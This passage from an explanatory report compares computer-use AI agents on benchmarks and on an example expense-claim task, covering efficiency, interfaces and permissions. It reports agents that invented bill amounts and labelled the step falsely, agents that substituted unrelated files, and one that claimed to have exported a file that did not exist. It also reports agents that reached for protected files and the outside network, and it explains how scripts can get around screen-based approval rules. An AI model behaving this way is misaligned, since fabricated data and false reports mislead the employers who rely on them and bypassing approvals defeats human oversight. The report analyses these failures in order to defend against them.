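The WebGames argument is harder to dismiss because it concerns the agent's loop of looking, thinking and acting. An agent that takes a screenshot, thinks for several seconds and then clicks will miss a moving target, however intelligent it is. But Steelman Labs gives no score for the models, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it is developing a faster controller for this problem. Few office tasks need fast reactions. Even in *OSWORLD 2.0*, only 6 of the 108 tasks involve a screen that keeps changing between the agent's screenshot and its click, such as a booking page with a moving pop-up.

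The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they have different tasks in mind. The taxi claim takes a person a few minutes and involves ordinary pages that stay still. The best agents now do tasks like this at least as well as most employees. A conference claim with eight receipts, a missing employee number and a change of policy halfway through is closer to the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, and an employer should still expect mistakes in a fair number of such claims.

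### Counting the extra steps

Two agents with the same success rate can take very different numbers of steps. Abhyankar and colleagues built OSWorld-Human to measure this. For each of the 369 tasks, two graduate students wrote down the fewest actions a person would need, and each checked the other's work. They allowed keyboard shortcuts but excluded scripts, which a typical user wouldn't write, except in operating-system tasks and tasks whose source used one.

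Each task has two versions of the route. One counts every action, and the other groups actions that need only one look at the screen, as batching does. Grouping cuts the average spreadsheet task from 13.6 steps to 5.9, but the average email task only from 9.6 to 8.8.

The score has a part for successes and a part for failures:

WES⁺ = average over all tasks of r × (human steps / agent steps)

WES⁻ = average over all tasks of −(1 − r) × (agent steps / step limit)

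WES stands for weighted efficiency score, and r is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it failed. If the shortest human route through the taxi claim has 20 actions, an agent that succeeds in 40 adds 20/40 = 0.5 to the first average. With a limit of 50 steps, an agent that fails after 40 adds −40/50 = −0.8 to the second average. One that fails after five adds only −5/50 = −0.1, because it wastes less time.

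Abhyankar and colleagues scored 16 agents from the May 2025 public leaderboard. The most efficient agent completed 41.4% of the tasks, but its WES⁺ was 28.2% when actions were counted separately and 17.4% when they were grouped. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

"Necessary" is a high standard here, because the human routes are the shortest that two people could find after studying each task, not recordings of first attempts. The students who scored 72.36% must have opened many wrong menus, but nobody counted their steps. Like OSWorld-Pro's progress labels, the score also penalizes careful agents. Four extra actions to check the taxi claim would cut the agent's efficiency from 1 to 20/24, or 0.83, unless the human route includes the same check.

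A more recent comparison favours the agent. In ARC-AGI-3, players have to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says in OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for action efficiency on 96% of the levels. This result makes it unwise to assume that current agents still take twice as many steps as a person, although the test doesn't cover office tasks.

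### Where the time goes

Abhyankar and colleagues also timed Agent S2 on 37 OSWorld tasks. It used GPT-4.1 to plan each step and then to assess whether the step had worked. The agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which they thought should take a typical user less than 30 seconds.

Planning and reflection accounted for 75% to 94% of the agent's delay, depending on the application. Clicks and keystrokes took only 0.9% to 2.3%, so speeding up these actions would save almost no time. By contrast, in the earlier estimate of 4.05 seconds for a person to enter the fare, thinking took a third of the time and moving and typing took the rest.

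The agent also slowed down as its history grew. A late step could take three times as long as an early one, so halving the number of steps could save more than half the time. Adding the accessibility tree usually made things worse, partly because the computer took 3 to 26 seconds to produce it. But in one image-editing task, the tree helped the agent finish in 17 steps instead of 49.

These timings are from 2025, and agents have since become much faster. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0 and takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 minutes for Sol. A skilled person takes about 96 minutes on the median task in the full benchmark.

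OpenAI's figures come from simulations of the delay on only some of the tasks, and the human figure is an estimate of active working time, so they don't establish that the agent is more than twice as fast as a person. More importantly, GPT-6 Astra earned only 72.6% of the credit, and a person who stopped with a quarter of the job wrong or missing would also take less time.

For an employer, the most useful figure is often the employee's time. Suppose an employee needs four minutes to file the taxi claim by hand. The agent takes six, the employee reviews the result for 20 seconds, and one claim in ten needs redoing. The employee then spends an average of

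20 + (0.1 × 240) = 44 seconds per claim

The agent is slower than the employee but still saves more than three minutes of the employee's time. It saves no time if the employee has to watch it work.

### From one step to a whole task

A simple calculation helps explain why the same agent can look excellent on OSWorld and poor on OSWorld 2.0. If each step succeeds with probability p, a single failure ruins the task, and the steps are independent, then the chance of completing a task of n steps is:

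success = pⁿ

In the June results, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, with one action per step and an average of 190.5 steps. That implies:

p = 0.185^(1/190.5) ≈ 0.991

So each step worked about 99.1% of the time. *OSWORLD 2.0* puts the average task in the original OSWorld at about 30 steps. At the same reliability, the agent should complete about 77% of those tasks, and it scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Task length alone could therefore account for most of the difference between 18.5% and 83.5%.

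Under the same formula, the agent would need to get 99.64% of steps right to complete half of the 190-step tasks, and about 99.94% to complete 90% of them. Completing 90% would mean cutting its failures from one step in 113 to one in about 1,800.

But the model is wrong in several ways, and the close match is partly luck. For example, p depends on what counts as a step. With batching, the same agent's success rate on the same tasks rose to 20.6%, but it took an average of 103 steps, which implies a lower p of 98.5%.

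Using the average length also distorts the result. Suppose half the tasks took 30 steps and half took 351, which still averages 190.5. At 99.1% per step, the agent would complete about 77% of the short tasks and 4% of the long ones. Its overall success rate would be about 41%, more than twice the 18.5% that the formula gives for the average length.

Agents can also recover from errors. If the agent clicks the wrong folder while looking for the taxi receipt, it can go back and try another. Suppose it makes a mistake in 3% of steps and repairs 70% of those mistakes. Unrepaired mistakes then occur in 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.9% of steps, which gives roughly the same 99.1% success rate per step. If it repaired 90% of its mistakes instead, its success on 190-step tasks would rise from 18% to about 56%, even if it made just as many mistakes. The agents that XLANG Lab studied made little effort to repair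 their mistakes, so better recovery may improve their success rates a lot.

Steps also differ in importance. An extra scroll on the policy page adds a second, while a wrong account code invalidates the claim. An average across all steps is therefore a poor measure of the few that decide the outcome.

Finally, long tasks are harder for reasons besides their number of steps. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, 43 of the 108 tasks depend on something that the instructions don't state, such as an employee number that appears only in an old expense report. In 39, the agent has to handle outdated or contradictory information. If it chooses the wrong spending limit at step 20, it can carry out the next 170 steps perfectly and still fail. This may be why the formula is less accurate when it predicts success on long tasks from success on short ones. A score of 83.5% on 30-step tasks implies a p of 99.4%, which predicts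 32% on the long tasks, but the actual score is 18.5%.

For a taxi claim of 40 steps, the two values of p give success rates of 70% and 79%, but both are for a model that newer ones have already overtaken. Running a hundred test claims with the agent the employer plans to use would be a better guide.

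## How agents work when they are free to leave the human path

An agent with a terminal could file the taxi claim without opening most of the screens in the step table. One command could extract the total from the receipt, another could download the policy page, and a third could send the completed form to the expense system. Because the designer based the agent's view, permissions and tests on a list of human steps, they need to know how much of that list still describes an agent that can write code. The evidence so far suggests that such an agent still follows most of the larger steps but does not perform most of the primitive actions.

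### 48 people and four agents on the same 16 tasks

The most direct comparison comes from Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, whose recordings of people at work came up earlier. They chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as copying figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet or designing a company's web page. They estimate that these tasks represent 71.9% of the daily activities in 287 US occupations that use computers.

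Three freelancers with relevant experience did each task, 48 people in all, using whatever software they liked. Four agents also did every task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source coding agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. All the agents could click and type as well as run code. This produced 112 trajectories, 64 from agents and 48 from people.

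A person's recording can't be laid beside an agent's as it stands, because one contains thousands of keystrokes and the other about 34 actions. The researchers therefore turned both into lists of steps:

1. Join consecutive key presses and scrolls, and treat two clicks within a tenth of a second as a double-click.
2. Cut the recording wherever the screen changes sharply, measured by the average squared difference between the pixels of successive screenshots.
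3. Have a language model rejoin neighbouring pieces that serve the same purpose, since zooming in on a page changes many pixels but not the task.
4. Have the model name the subgoal of each piece, then group the subgoals into larger ones until they reach the whole task.
5. Have the model pair the person's steps with the agent's, and correct the pairs by hand.

They then calculated two percentages:

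match = paired steps in both lists / all steps in both lists

order = paired steps in the same order / all paired steps

If an employee's list has six steps, an agent's has four, and three steps from each pair up, the match is 6/10 = 60%.

People and agents matched on 83.0% of steps, and 99.8% of the matched steps were in the same order. The study's appendix gives a lower match of 74.6% across all person-agent pairs, but 84.4% when the agent reached the end and the person used no AI. Two people doing the same task matched on 83.5% of steps, so on any of these figures an agent's outline is fairly close to a colleague's. The order figure is less impressive than it looks, because it ignores unmatched steps and because some steps can only happen in one order, such as doing an analysis before presenting it.

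Most of the similarity disappears in the smaller steps inside each pair, where agents matched 34.9% of the steps of people who wrote code and 7.1% of the steps of people who didn't. Where people opened PowerPoint or the design tool Figma, agents wrote Python or HTML. The main text gives the agents' rate of writing code as 93.8%, but the appendix gives it as 100%. In data analysis and administration, the runs without code were those where OpenHands got stuck looking for the files.

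### Fast, cheap and often wrong

On tasks that both agents and people completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, or about one-eighth as long. The study's introduction describes agents as 88.3% to 96.6% faster, but the higher figure is a reduction in actions, not in time. Counting actions overstates the agents' advantage because an agent can type an entire file in a single action.

People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o (96.2% less) and $2.39 with Claude (90.4% less). But these figures don't cover ChatGPT Agent or Manus, and they leave out the cost of checking the work. People scored 84.6% on the tasks' checkpoints, while the agents averaged 47.3% and OpenHands with Claude scored 50.3%. If a person had to redo half of the tasks given to OpenHands with Claude from scratch, its average cost per task would rise from $2.39 to about $14.80 (2.39 +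 0.5 × 24.79), not including the cost of finding out which tasks to redo.

Some errors were worse than a low score shows. One agent couldn't read the pictures of bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. An expense claim with an invented fare would look as tidy as a correct one. Another agent couldn't extract figures from the company reports it had received, so it searched the web and used other files.

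The bills task also shows where human steps still help. When Wang and colleagues gave the agent a person's workflow, it looked at the bills one by one and filled in the spreadsheet correctly. On a data task, the agent failed because it couldn't get through the file browser, and a human workflow made no difference. The agent probably had the right plan but couldn't carry it out. Once a person had collected the files, the agent finished the analysis, and the job took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone.

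### What newer agents do

Those agents are from 2025, so their success rates can't be used to estimate those of current agents. The way agents work has changed less, although newer agents seem more likely to combine writing code with using the screen.

Agents limited to the screen still choose much the same methods as people. In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) labelled recordings from their earlier accessibility study at several levels, from keystrokes up to goals. On a scale from 0 to 100, the agent's similarity to sighted people was 42.8 for patterns of clicks and keystrokes and 73.5 for methods such as "open" or "edit". Sighted people compared with one another scored 86.2 for clicks and keystrokes and 76.8 for methods, so the agent differed from them mainly in its clicks and keystrokes.

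The agent skipped many of the side tasks people did, such as looking for help or closing extra windows, and made fewer corrections. It pursued 45 distinct goals, compared with 86 for the sighted participants, although eight people would show more variety than one agent in any case.

When an agent can use both the screen and commands, it may switch between them several times. *Qwen-UI-Agent* learns to do this during training, instead of treating commands as an occasional fallback. *WeaveBench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 changed the first of a series of desktop settings by clicking, then used a command to confirm the change. It decided that 12 separate clicks would be wasteful, so it changed the rest with a short script and used the screen only for the visual evidence the task required.

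Working through code is still faster than using the screen, but not always more accurate. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared agents on 343 tasks that can be done either way. Claude Code, which used commands, took an average of 141 seconds per task. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which used the screen, averaged 288 and 622 seconds, but both passed more tasks than Claude Code. The agents used different models, so the choice between commands and the screen may explain only part of the difference.

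### Does looking at the screen make an agent better?

*RecreationWorld* (Bai, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) gives an agent a running application and asks it to build a working copy. The task requires both routes, because the agent has to explore the original to learn what it does and then write the code for the copy. The benchmark has 250 tasks across Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web, and hidden tests check how each copy looks and behaves.

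GPT-6 Astra scored highest of ten models, with 58.1%, but passed all the behavioural tests on only 2.8% of the tasks. The Alibaba team also sorted the tool calls of four models by purpose. GPT-6 Astra used 72.9% of its calls to look at the screen (49.5%) or act on it (23.4%), the largest share of the four.

Four models are too few to show that agents do better when they use the screen more, because almost anything unusual about the best one will seem to go with success. The pattern also doesn't hold among the other three. GLM-5.3 scored lowest of the four, at 24.4%, and made 42.3% of its calls to the screen. Claude Opus 5 came second with 44.2%, and in a separate comparison it made only 28.6% of its calls to the screen.

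The models also differ in many ways besides their use of the screen. A stronger model might both explore an application more thoroughly and write better code, without either causing the other. GLM-5.3 received only text descriptions of the screen, so it learned less each time it looked. How much an agent needs to look also depends on the task. It has to explore an application to copy it, but may need to see very little to file a taxi claim.

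Even the shares are hard to interpret, because a single click and a script containing fifty clicks each count as one call. Claude Opus 5 wrote a script that moved through an application's menus and saved eight screenshots, which counted as one command. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of screen calls fell from 40.6% to 28.6% because the number of commands almost tripled. The number of screen calls per task hardly changed, going from 106 to 108.

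Testing whether screen use causes success would require giving the same model the same tasks and varying how much it could look at the screen. The closest experiment in *RecreationWorld* varied how the model issued its screen actions. Claude Opus 4.8 rebuilt 50 Windows applications once with a separate call for each action, and once with programs that combined many actions. Combining actions produced similar scores with far fewer calls, and cut the estimated cost per task from $90.50 to $41.58. Each method had only one run per task, but the result suggests that the number of calls matters less than what the agent learns from them.

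### What people prefer to watch

Employers may care how an agent works even when the result is right. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users wrote their own tasks and watched two anonymous agents attempt them on identical cloud computers. They then said which agent they preferred and whether each had done the task correctly. The researchers analysed 2,201 votes on 12 agents from 2024 and 2025.

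Correctness was the factor most strongly linked to which agent users preferred. When both agents were correct, users didn't consistently favour the one that was faster or took fewer steps. In 100 cases that the researchers examined more closely, users sometimes preferred an agent that had failed but had understood the request, made useful progress or tried to repair its mistakes.

Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. This is a correlation, and better agents may be better at knowing when to ask. It still fits the taxi claim, where an employee would probably welcome one question about a $5 tip but resent being asked about every field.

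CoAct-1, the agent that could also write code, had completed 60.1% of the tasks in the OSWorld-Verified benchmark, but users judged only 41.8% of its attempts correct. It tended to use code where clicking would have worked better, and its coding errors didn't appear in the screen replay. It also ranked just below OpenAI's Operator, even though Operator was correct only 37.4% of the time.

That last gap is small. The ranking uses the same kind of rating as chess, in which the expected share of wins is:

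1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

Operator's 21-point lead means users would prefer it about 53% of the time, and CoAct-1 had only 110 votes. Voters also saw only the screen, so they saw less of an agent's work when it worked elsewhere. The result is better evidence that people dislike work they can't follow than that they dislike code.

### Permissions that a script can avoid

The rule "Get approval before clicking Submit" doesn't stop a command that sends the claim directly to the expense system. Holding the browser's network request, as suggested earlier, doesn't help if the command sends its own request outside the browser. A script can also press the button itself, much as Claude Opus 5's script moved through the menus. In *OpenGCUA* (2026), one program can contain clicks, shell commands and API calls. A harness that checks one tool call at a time might check only the request to run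 that program.

Current products control an agent's actions on the screen separately from its direct work with files and commands. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a guide to letting its Codex agent operate Mac applications, explains that approving an application covers Codex's on-screen actions in it, while file edits and shell commands follow other settings. Codex can't operate a terminal through the screen, because that could bypass its security rules.

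Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, chooses for itself how to reach a service. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, it uses a direct connection if one exists, then a browser, and the screen only if neither works. It may therefore search an employee's mailbox through a mail connection, with whatever access that connection has, when the employee expected it to search on the screen.

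Screen control also has gaps. Cowork asks before using each application, but no sandbox (a barrier that limits what a program can reach) separates the agent from the applications. Clicking a link in an approved email program can open a browser the user never approved. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that approving a terminal application is equivalent to giving the agent shell access, and it only lets the agent click in terminal applications.

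For the taxi claim, the designer should rewrite any rule that names a button or a window so that it limits the effect instead:

| Step | Rule written for the screen | How a script could avoid it | Rule that covers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Find the email | Don't click "Send" or "Delete" | Send or delete mail through the mail service | Give the agent a read-only connection to a folder of travel receipts |
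| 3.4 Attach the receipt | Choose only the downloaded receipt | Upload any file on the computer | Let the agent's user account read only the claim folder |
| 4.4 Submit | Ask before clicking "Submit" | Send the claim without opening the form | Let the agent's expense account create drafts but not submit them |

Bai and colleagues protected their test in a similar way. They ran each agent under a restricted user account, and most platforms also limited its network access. The agents repeatedly issued commands aimed at the outside network or protected files, so the team concluded that instructions alone weren't enough. The team counted these commands whether or not they succeeded, and some may have had an innocent purpose.

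### Scores that penalise a better route

Suppose the agent files a correct claim in four calls: it reads the receipt, reads the policy page, sends the claim after getting approval, and reads back the saved record. It passes a final-state check but gets no credit from action matching, and it fails any subgoal test that includes "opens the claim form".

The efficiency score from OSWorld-Human has the opposite problem, because it doesn't account for how much work each call contains. Dividing the 20 human steps by the agent's 4 gives a score of 5, so the agent appears five times as efficient as the best human route. Time and cost are fairer measures here than steps.

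The tester can keep the subgoals by defining them as facts to check instead of screens to reach. An agent can satisfy "has the current account code" and "the draft contains the right amount" by clicking or by writing a script. If the test is meant to measure how well the agent uses the screen, the tester still has to remove other ways to do the task, such as the terminal in OSWorld.

A direct request can also skip checks that run only on the form's page, such as one that refuses receipts that are too old. The agent can miss new notices there too, such as one asking for the reason for any taxi ride over $40. The step table probably doesn't mention that notice, because an employee would see it without looking for it. The tester should add such a notice to a few test claims and check that the saved claims follow it.

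### Whether a reviewer can follow the work

Screenshots of an agent that works through code may show little more than an empty desktop and a finished claim. A written summary can be worse than none if it is false. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the label for a step described a script that extracted data from five receipts, but the agent had invented the five entries. The label repeated the user's instruction, and the agent hadn't disclosed what it did.

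People who work on the screen also see each result appear, so they can check as they go. The freelancers in the same study made more separate checks when a program produced the output. Those who handed a whole task to AI took 17.7% longer than those who used no AI, partly because they had to review and debug its work. They may also have had less experience with the task.

The reply is that a script can be a better record than hundreds of clicks. For the taxi claim, it might be as short as this:

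total = read_total("receipt.pdf")

code = find_code("policy.html", "client visit")

create_draft(total, code, "receipt.pdf")

These three lines show where the fare and the account code came from, which screenshots may leave unclear. If the agent had made up the fare, the first line might read "total = 48.20", and a reviewer could see at once that the number had no source. The accounts department could also run the same script on last month's claims and compare the results.

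But the script doesn't show that the agent read the receipt correctly. If the receipt is a creased photograph, read_total may rely on an AI model, and the line looks the same whether it returns 48.20 or 43.20. An employee who can't read code also can't tell whether find_code opens the policy page. So the harness should save the script, the value each line returned, and a picture of the receipt with the finished draft.

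For a single claim, most employees would be better off with the picture and the draft, which they can compare in about 20 seconds. For 300 claims, there would be too many screenshots to read, while a programmer could check one short script and then compare a sample of receipts with the saved amounts. But if the agent writes a new script for each claim, someone has to check all 300 scripts, which removes this advantage.

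An employer can test both records by planting the same errors in claims filed each way: a wrong fare of $43.20, last month's account code, and a receipt from another ride. The people who will review the claims should then look for the errors while someone records how many they find and how long they take. They will probably find the old account code more easily with the script and the wrong fare more easily with the picture of the receipt.

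## Choosing between screen actions, commands and APIs

Agents that are free to choose tend to write code, but the designer can still decide which methods they can use at each step of the taxi claim. The best recent tests suggest that this choice depends mostly on whether the available commands can do everything the task needs. If they can, current models do about as well with commands as with the screen, but they do much worse with commands if something is missing.

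### What a fair test holds fixed

Most published scores can't show which interface is better. Researchers usually test screen agents on one set of tasks and command-line agents on another, with different starting files and checkers, so a gap between two scores could come from any of these. A fair test keeps four things the same:

- **The task**, in words that describe the result and don't mention a button or a command
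- **The starting state**, including the same files and settings
- **The checker**, which should look only at what the agent leaves behind
- **The model**, with the same limits on time and effort

A comparison of screen actions with commands or APIs should change only the actions, and neither side should be able to use the other's. Artificial Analysis's office test came close to this standard when it repeated its tasks with code, which scored two to three points higher and cost a third to a half as much.

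Using the same tasks also lets the tester compare results claim by claim. Suppose an agent files 100 test claims through the screen and the same 100 through an API. Both routes succeed on 85 and both fail on 4, so those 89 claims don't show which route is better. Of the other 11, 9 succeed only through the API and 2 only through the screen. If the routes were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6.5% of the time. This is some evidence that the API works better, but the tester should run more claims before paying anyone to build on it.

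### 440 tasks by screen and by command

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, held the first three conditions fixed on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, from spreadsheets to audio editing. (This is Xiao Zhou, not the Shuyan Zhou who led WebArena.) They took tasks from OpenComputer, rewrote the instructions to remove directions such as which menu to open, and dropped tasks that made sense through only one interface.

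The screen agents received screenshots and could click, drag, scroll and type. The command agents used CLI-Anything, a project that packages desktop applications as sets of commands for agents. They could use the command line to find these commands and inspect files, but weren't allowed to edit files directly or write a script to do the job. The test compares the screen with a fixed list of commands, and doesn't show what an agent could do with unrestricted code. The restrictions were written in the agents' prompts, which is a weaker safeguard than removing the other tools.

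The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command agent, GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. These are different models because Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 only with commands. Three other models worked both ways:

| Model | Passed by screen | Passed by command | Time by screen | Time by command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 seconds | 249 seconds |
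| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 seconds | 209 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% | Not tested | 188 seconds |

The same model scored 24 to 35 points higher with screen actions than with commands, a much larger gap than the 11 points between the two best agents. But GPT-5.5 passed twice as many tasks with commands as GPT-5.4, so a stronger model can make much better use of the same commands. There is no screen result for GPT-5.5, so its gap could be close to 35 points or close to zero.

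The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Screen, GPT-5.4 | Commands, GPT-5.5 | Commands after repair, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| 3D design | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
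| **All 440 tasks** | **59.1%** | **48.2%** | **69.3%** |

Commands did best when the result was a well-defined structure. In one task, agents had to draw a four-page diagram with labelled boxes and connecting lines. The command agents added each page, box and line directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing. Screen actions worked best where the application already guided the user through the job. In the audio editor Audacity, the screen agents added four chapter labels through the ordinary menus, but the available commands couldn't reliably save labels in the project.

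### Why the two kinds of agent failed

Zhou and colleagues read 80 failed attempts from each of the two best agents. Among the command-side failures, 93.8% came from commands that didn't exist or didn't work as documented. For example, an agent had to rename four objects in a file from FreeCAD, a 3D design program. The command crashed because it required a different file format, and the agent gave up.

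Other command failures came from details that a person at the screen never has to think about. In another FreeCAD task, the agent had to add a sphere and label it "Planet". A person who adds a sphere through the menu gets an object with the internal name "Sphere" and then changes only the label. The agent used "Planet" as the internal name too, so the checker couldn't find the object it expected. Similarly, if an expense form fills in the employee's cost centre automatically, a claim created by an API call may arrive without one.

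Screen agents got the procedure wrong in 61.3% of the sampled failures, for instance by doing things in the wrong order or stopping too early. In the other 38.7%, they couldn't find a control or use it correctly. One agent created three audio labels correctly, clicked through an export window and reported that it had finished, but the exported file didn't exist.

The researchers tested whether a written procedure would prevent many of these errors by giving GPT-5.4 the menu paths, the order of actions and the confirmations to expect on 176 tasks. The pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or about one extra task, although the average time fell by a fifth. Work2Skill and LegacyWorld found much larger benefits from written steps. Part of the reason may be that Zhou and colleagues' original instructions already described the required result precisely, so the steps added little except directions.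 For the taxi claim, "the account code comes from the policy page" probably helps a current agent more than "click the third field".

### Why 69.3% is an upper bound

Zhou and colleagues found that the original commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the checkers looked for. GPT-5.5 then repaired or added commands until every condition could be met, and its pass rate on the tasks rose from 48.2% to 69.3%.

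The repairs used the checkers' own requirements. An employer building commands for an expense system wouldn't know in advance which details will matter, so it should expect a smaller benefit. The researchers therefore treat 69.3% as an upper bound on what better commands could have achieved for this model here. A stronger model could score higher with the same commands.

The repaired commands also fixed less than the failure analysis might suggest. GPT-5.5 had failed 51.8% of the tasks. If 93.8% of those failures came only from gaps in the commands, filling the gaps should have recovered

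0.938 × 51.8 ≈ 49 points

The actual gain was 21 points. A task that fails because a command is missing can still fail once the command exists, for example because the agent chooses the wrong command. Results on browser tasks didn't improve, and those on spreadsheets and documents fell by only two and three tasks, which could be chance.

### When both routes offer the same operations

*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (November 2026) describes a comparison without this coverage problem. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck of Carnegie Mellon built software for four research competitions and gave the same model, a version of Google's Gemini Flash, either a screen or text calls that performed the same operations.

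| Competition task | Screen | API | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a place in a 3D building from a description | 85.2 | 83.9 | +1.3 |
| Find a place by asking a guide for directions | 63.4 | 67.4 | −4.0 |
| Select part of a 3D scan, such as a drawer handle | 28.1 | 26.7 | +1.4 |
| Mark the objects in a video that fit a description | 94.6 | 95.8 | −1.2 |

Each row uses its competition's own measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, so the scores aren't comparable between rows. In every row, the screen and API scores differ by at most four points, and each is higher in two rows.

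This comparison is the best controlled, because the model, the task and the available operations stay the same, but it is also the furthest from office work. Aggarwal and Welleck designed the screens for these tasks, with large, relevant controls, and an old expense form may be much harder to use. They compare accuracy but not speed or cost, and they expect the two interfaces to differ in efficiency.

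Together with the 440-task test, it suggests that agents' difficulty using screens is no longer the main reason to prefer an API. An employer that gets poor results from an API should first check whether its calls cover everything the job requires. If the results are good, the employer still shouldn't assume that an agent would do much worse using the screen.

### How the gap narrowed

Two years earlier, working through the screen was clearly the weaker approach. Aggarwal and Welleck say screen agents lagged far behind then, and part of their evidence is *Beyond Browsing* (2024), a paper by Song and colleagues on web agents that use APIs. In 2025, CoAct-1, the agent from the *Computer Agent Arena* votes, combined the two approaches by adding code to a screen agent.

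The November paper relies on two sources for its claim that the gap has since narrowed. One is the same pair's earlier paper, *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026), in which agents attempted 300 software-engineering tasks in the code editor VS Code. The agents worked either through the screen alone or with two additional tools, one for editing files and one for running commands.

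| Model | Screen alone | With file and command tools | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10.5% | 45.5% | 35.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 17.7% | 49.4% | 31.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 22.9% | 50.7% | 27.8 points |

The gap shrank by about seven points in the seven months between the first and last of these models, but 27.8 points is still a large gap. The models are well over a year old, and the limit of 20 steps per task probably hurt the screen agents most, since they need more steps to edit a file. On one set of tasks about completing short functions, the screen agents scored 25%, while agents with the extra tools scored 100%.

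The other source is *ApprenticeBench* (2026), from the company NeoCognition. According to the November paper, the strongest agents in that test did at least as well through the screen as through APIs. The claim that the gap has closed therefore depends on this result and the four competitions, because the software-engineering tests show only that the gap was narrowing.

In *Programming with Pixels*, agents that had both routes used only the file and command tools to complete functions and only the screen to change the editor's settings. When they had to reproduce a web page from a picture, 87.5% of their actions were on the screen, where they could compare their version with the original. A designer who offers both routes can therefore expect a reasonable agent to switch between them without a rule for every step.

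### The case for interfaces built for agents

SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2024, was an influential argument for designing software around the model. Its developers gave it commands and feedback suited to a language model for finding files, editing them and running tests. Zhu and Cai report that it solved 12.5% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, on the first attempt. That score is now only of historical interest, but they draw from it the lasting lesson that changing the interface alone can change what a model achieves.

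A designer then needs to know what makes an interface good for an agent. Software companies have been changing their interfaces for years, so Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, compared releases by giving the same agents the same 255 tasks in old and new versions of six desktop programs. The agents operated each program through its software development kit (SDK), the functions it offers to programmers. An agent passed a task if any of its three attempts succeeded.

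Both models did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all six programs. The largest improvement was in QGIS, a mapping program, where one model rose from 41% to 69% and the other from 33% to 65%. One task was to colour a map of countries by GDP in equal steps. In the old release, the agent had to construct eleven ranges itself, and it failed after 33 turns and 662,000 input tokens. The new release has one operation that creates the ranges from their width, and the same agent finished in 11 turns with 36,000 tokens.

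Wu and colleagues trace the differences in performance to three properties, which translate easily to an expense system:

| Property | What it means | In the taxi claim |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverability | The agent can find each operation and learn how to use it | The description of create_draft lists the valid account codes |
| Granularity | Operations match what users want to do | One call creates a draft, instead of one call per field |
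| Observability | The agent can read back what it changed | The call returns the saved amount, code and attachment |

They then built ANIS, a system that generates commands with these properties from an installed program. It keeps a command only if it can verify the command's lasting effect, and it pairs commands that change something with commands that read the result. It can also combine several commands into one that achieves a larger goal, after replaying the sequence on a fresh file to check that it works.

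On 368 tasks in eight programs, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded 68.5% of the time with the SDK, 72.3% with the basic commands and 74.5% with the combined commands. It also used about 73% fewer tokens during the tasks with the basic commands than with the SDK, so these commands may be more valuable for saving money than for improving accuracy. All three interfaces are programmatic, so the results don't show whether generated commands work better than screen actions.

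The same model scored only 17.4% with CLI-Anything, the command set in Zhou and colleagues' test. The tasks and models differ, but both results suggest CLI-Anything is a weak command interface. Much of the screen's lead in the 440-task test may therefore be due to this particular command set.

Larger operations can be risky, though. A single call that fills in a claim, adds the attachments and submits it would be convenient for the agent, but the employee would have no chance to check the draft. Submission should therefore stay a separate call.

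An agent that acts on the screen can still benefit from reading a program's internal data. *StateAct*, a 2026 method that prioritizes program state over screenshots, raised a 31-billion-parameter model's score from 66.9 to 81.1 on OSWorld-Verified and from 7.6 to 43.2 on OSWorld 2.0. The much larger gain on OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks, makes sense because an agent that can look up a saved value doesn't have to remember a screen it saw 200 steps ago.

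A service can also check a structured call before acting on it, and Zhu and Cai add that the service can log each request. In the taxi claim, the expense system could reject an amount of "4820" with no decimal point before saving anything, and the log would contain the rejected value, whereas a log of clicks would contain only screen positions.

Most websites don't offer such calls to the public. WebMCP, a proposed browser standard, would let a site publish its own calls for agents. For example, an expense site could offer create_draft alongside its ordinary form. WebMCP helps only where both the site and the browser support it, so a designer should check for that support before relying on it.

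### The case for the human screen

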